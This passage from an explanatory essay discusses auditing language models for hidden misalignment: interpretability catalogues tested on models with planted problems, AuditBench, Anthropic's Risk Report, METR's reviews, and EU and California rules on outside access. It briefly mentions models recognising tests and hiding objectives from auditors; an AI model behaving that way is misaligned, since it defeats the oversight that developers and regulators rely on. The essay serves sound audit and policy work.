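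Nanda and colleagues do not ask everyone to stop pursuing full reverse-engineering, which they regard as one bet among several, but they want its supporters to show results on practical tasks too. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people still work on it. A reasonable compromise for catalogues would be to keep mapping mechanisms while regularly testing the entries on models with planted problems. Researchers could run AuditBench's agent with and without the catalogue and count correct findings, false alarms and hours spent. If the catalogue made no difference after several rounds, it would have to be justified by its scientific value rather than its use in audits.

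### Open and closed models

Anyone can catalogue an open-weight model once its weights are public, but before then outsiders have no more access to it than to a closed model. A public catalogue could therefore inform a developer's own audit, or another company's decision about whether to build a product on a released model. That company would have the weights and could take as long as it liked. It would usually lack the training data that three teams relied on in the hidden-objective game, unless it chose a fully open model such as Olmo 3.

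For a closed model, the developer has to run the pipeline or let an outsider run it. The developer could build a private catalogue of its earlier models, which are likely to be better references than open models from other families. Open models would still be useful for developing the tools. For example, in October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published code in *Circuits Updates* for an improved way to read out the concepts in a model's middle layers, with a Neuronpedia demonstration on a Qwen model. A developer could apply the same kind of tool to an unreleased model and share only the results.

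Outsiders would then have to judge results they could not reproduce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates how much could depend on those results. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company does not know about. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment, which is where evidence from a catalogue would belong. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

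METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, so they could not test the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

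Anthropic gave METR much more information for its next review, which covered the risks of AI that automates research. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR received the private report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on what was removed. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but better access led to a more specific disagreement. METR thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

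These arrangements were voluntary, but Article 92 of the EU's AI Act legally allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to cover a model's internals, though it does not mention weights or activations. The Commission can use this power only when a company's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, so Article 92 does not provide for routine audits before release. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit, with exceptions, to having independent evaluators assess their most capable models.

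California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it does not give those evaluators a right of access. An outside auditor would still need the developer's permission to run a catalogue's pipeline on an unreleased American model.

The developer could give useful evidence without sharing its weights. An outside group could supply test models, some with planted problems and some without, and ask the developer to run its private pipeline on them. The group would learn how many problems the pipeline finds and how many harmless models it flags. The test models would have to resemble the developer's own in size and training, since in AuditBench a change in the training method alone removed the benefit of the white-box tools.
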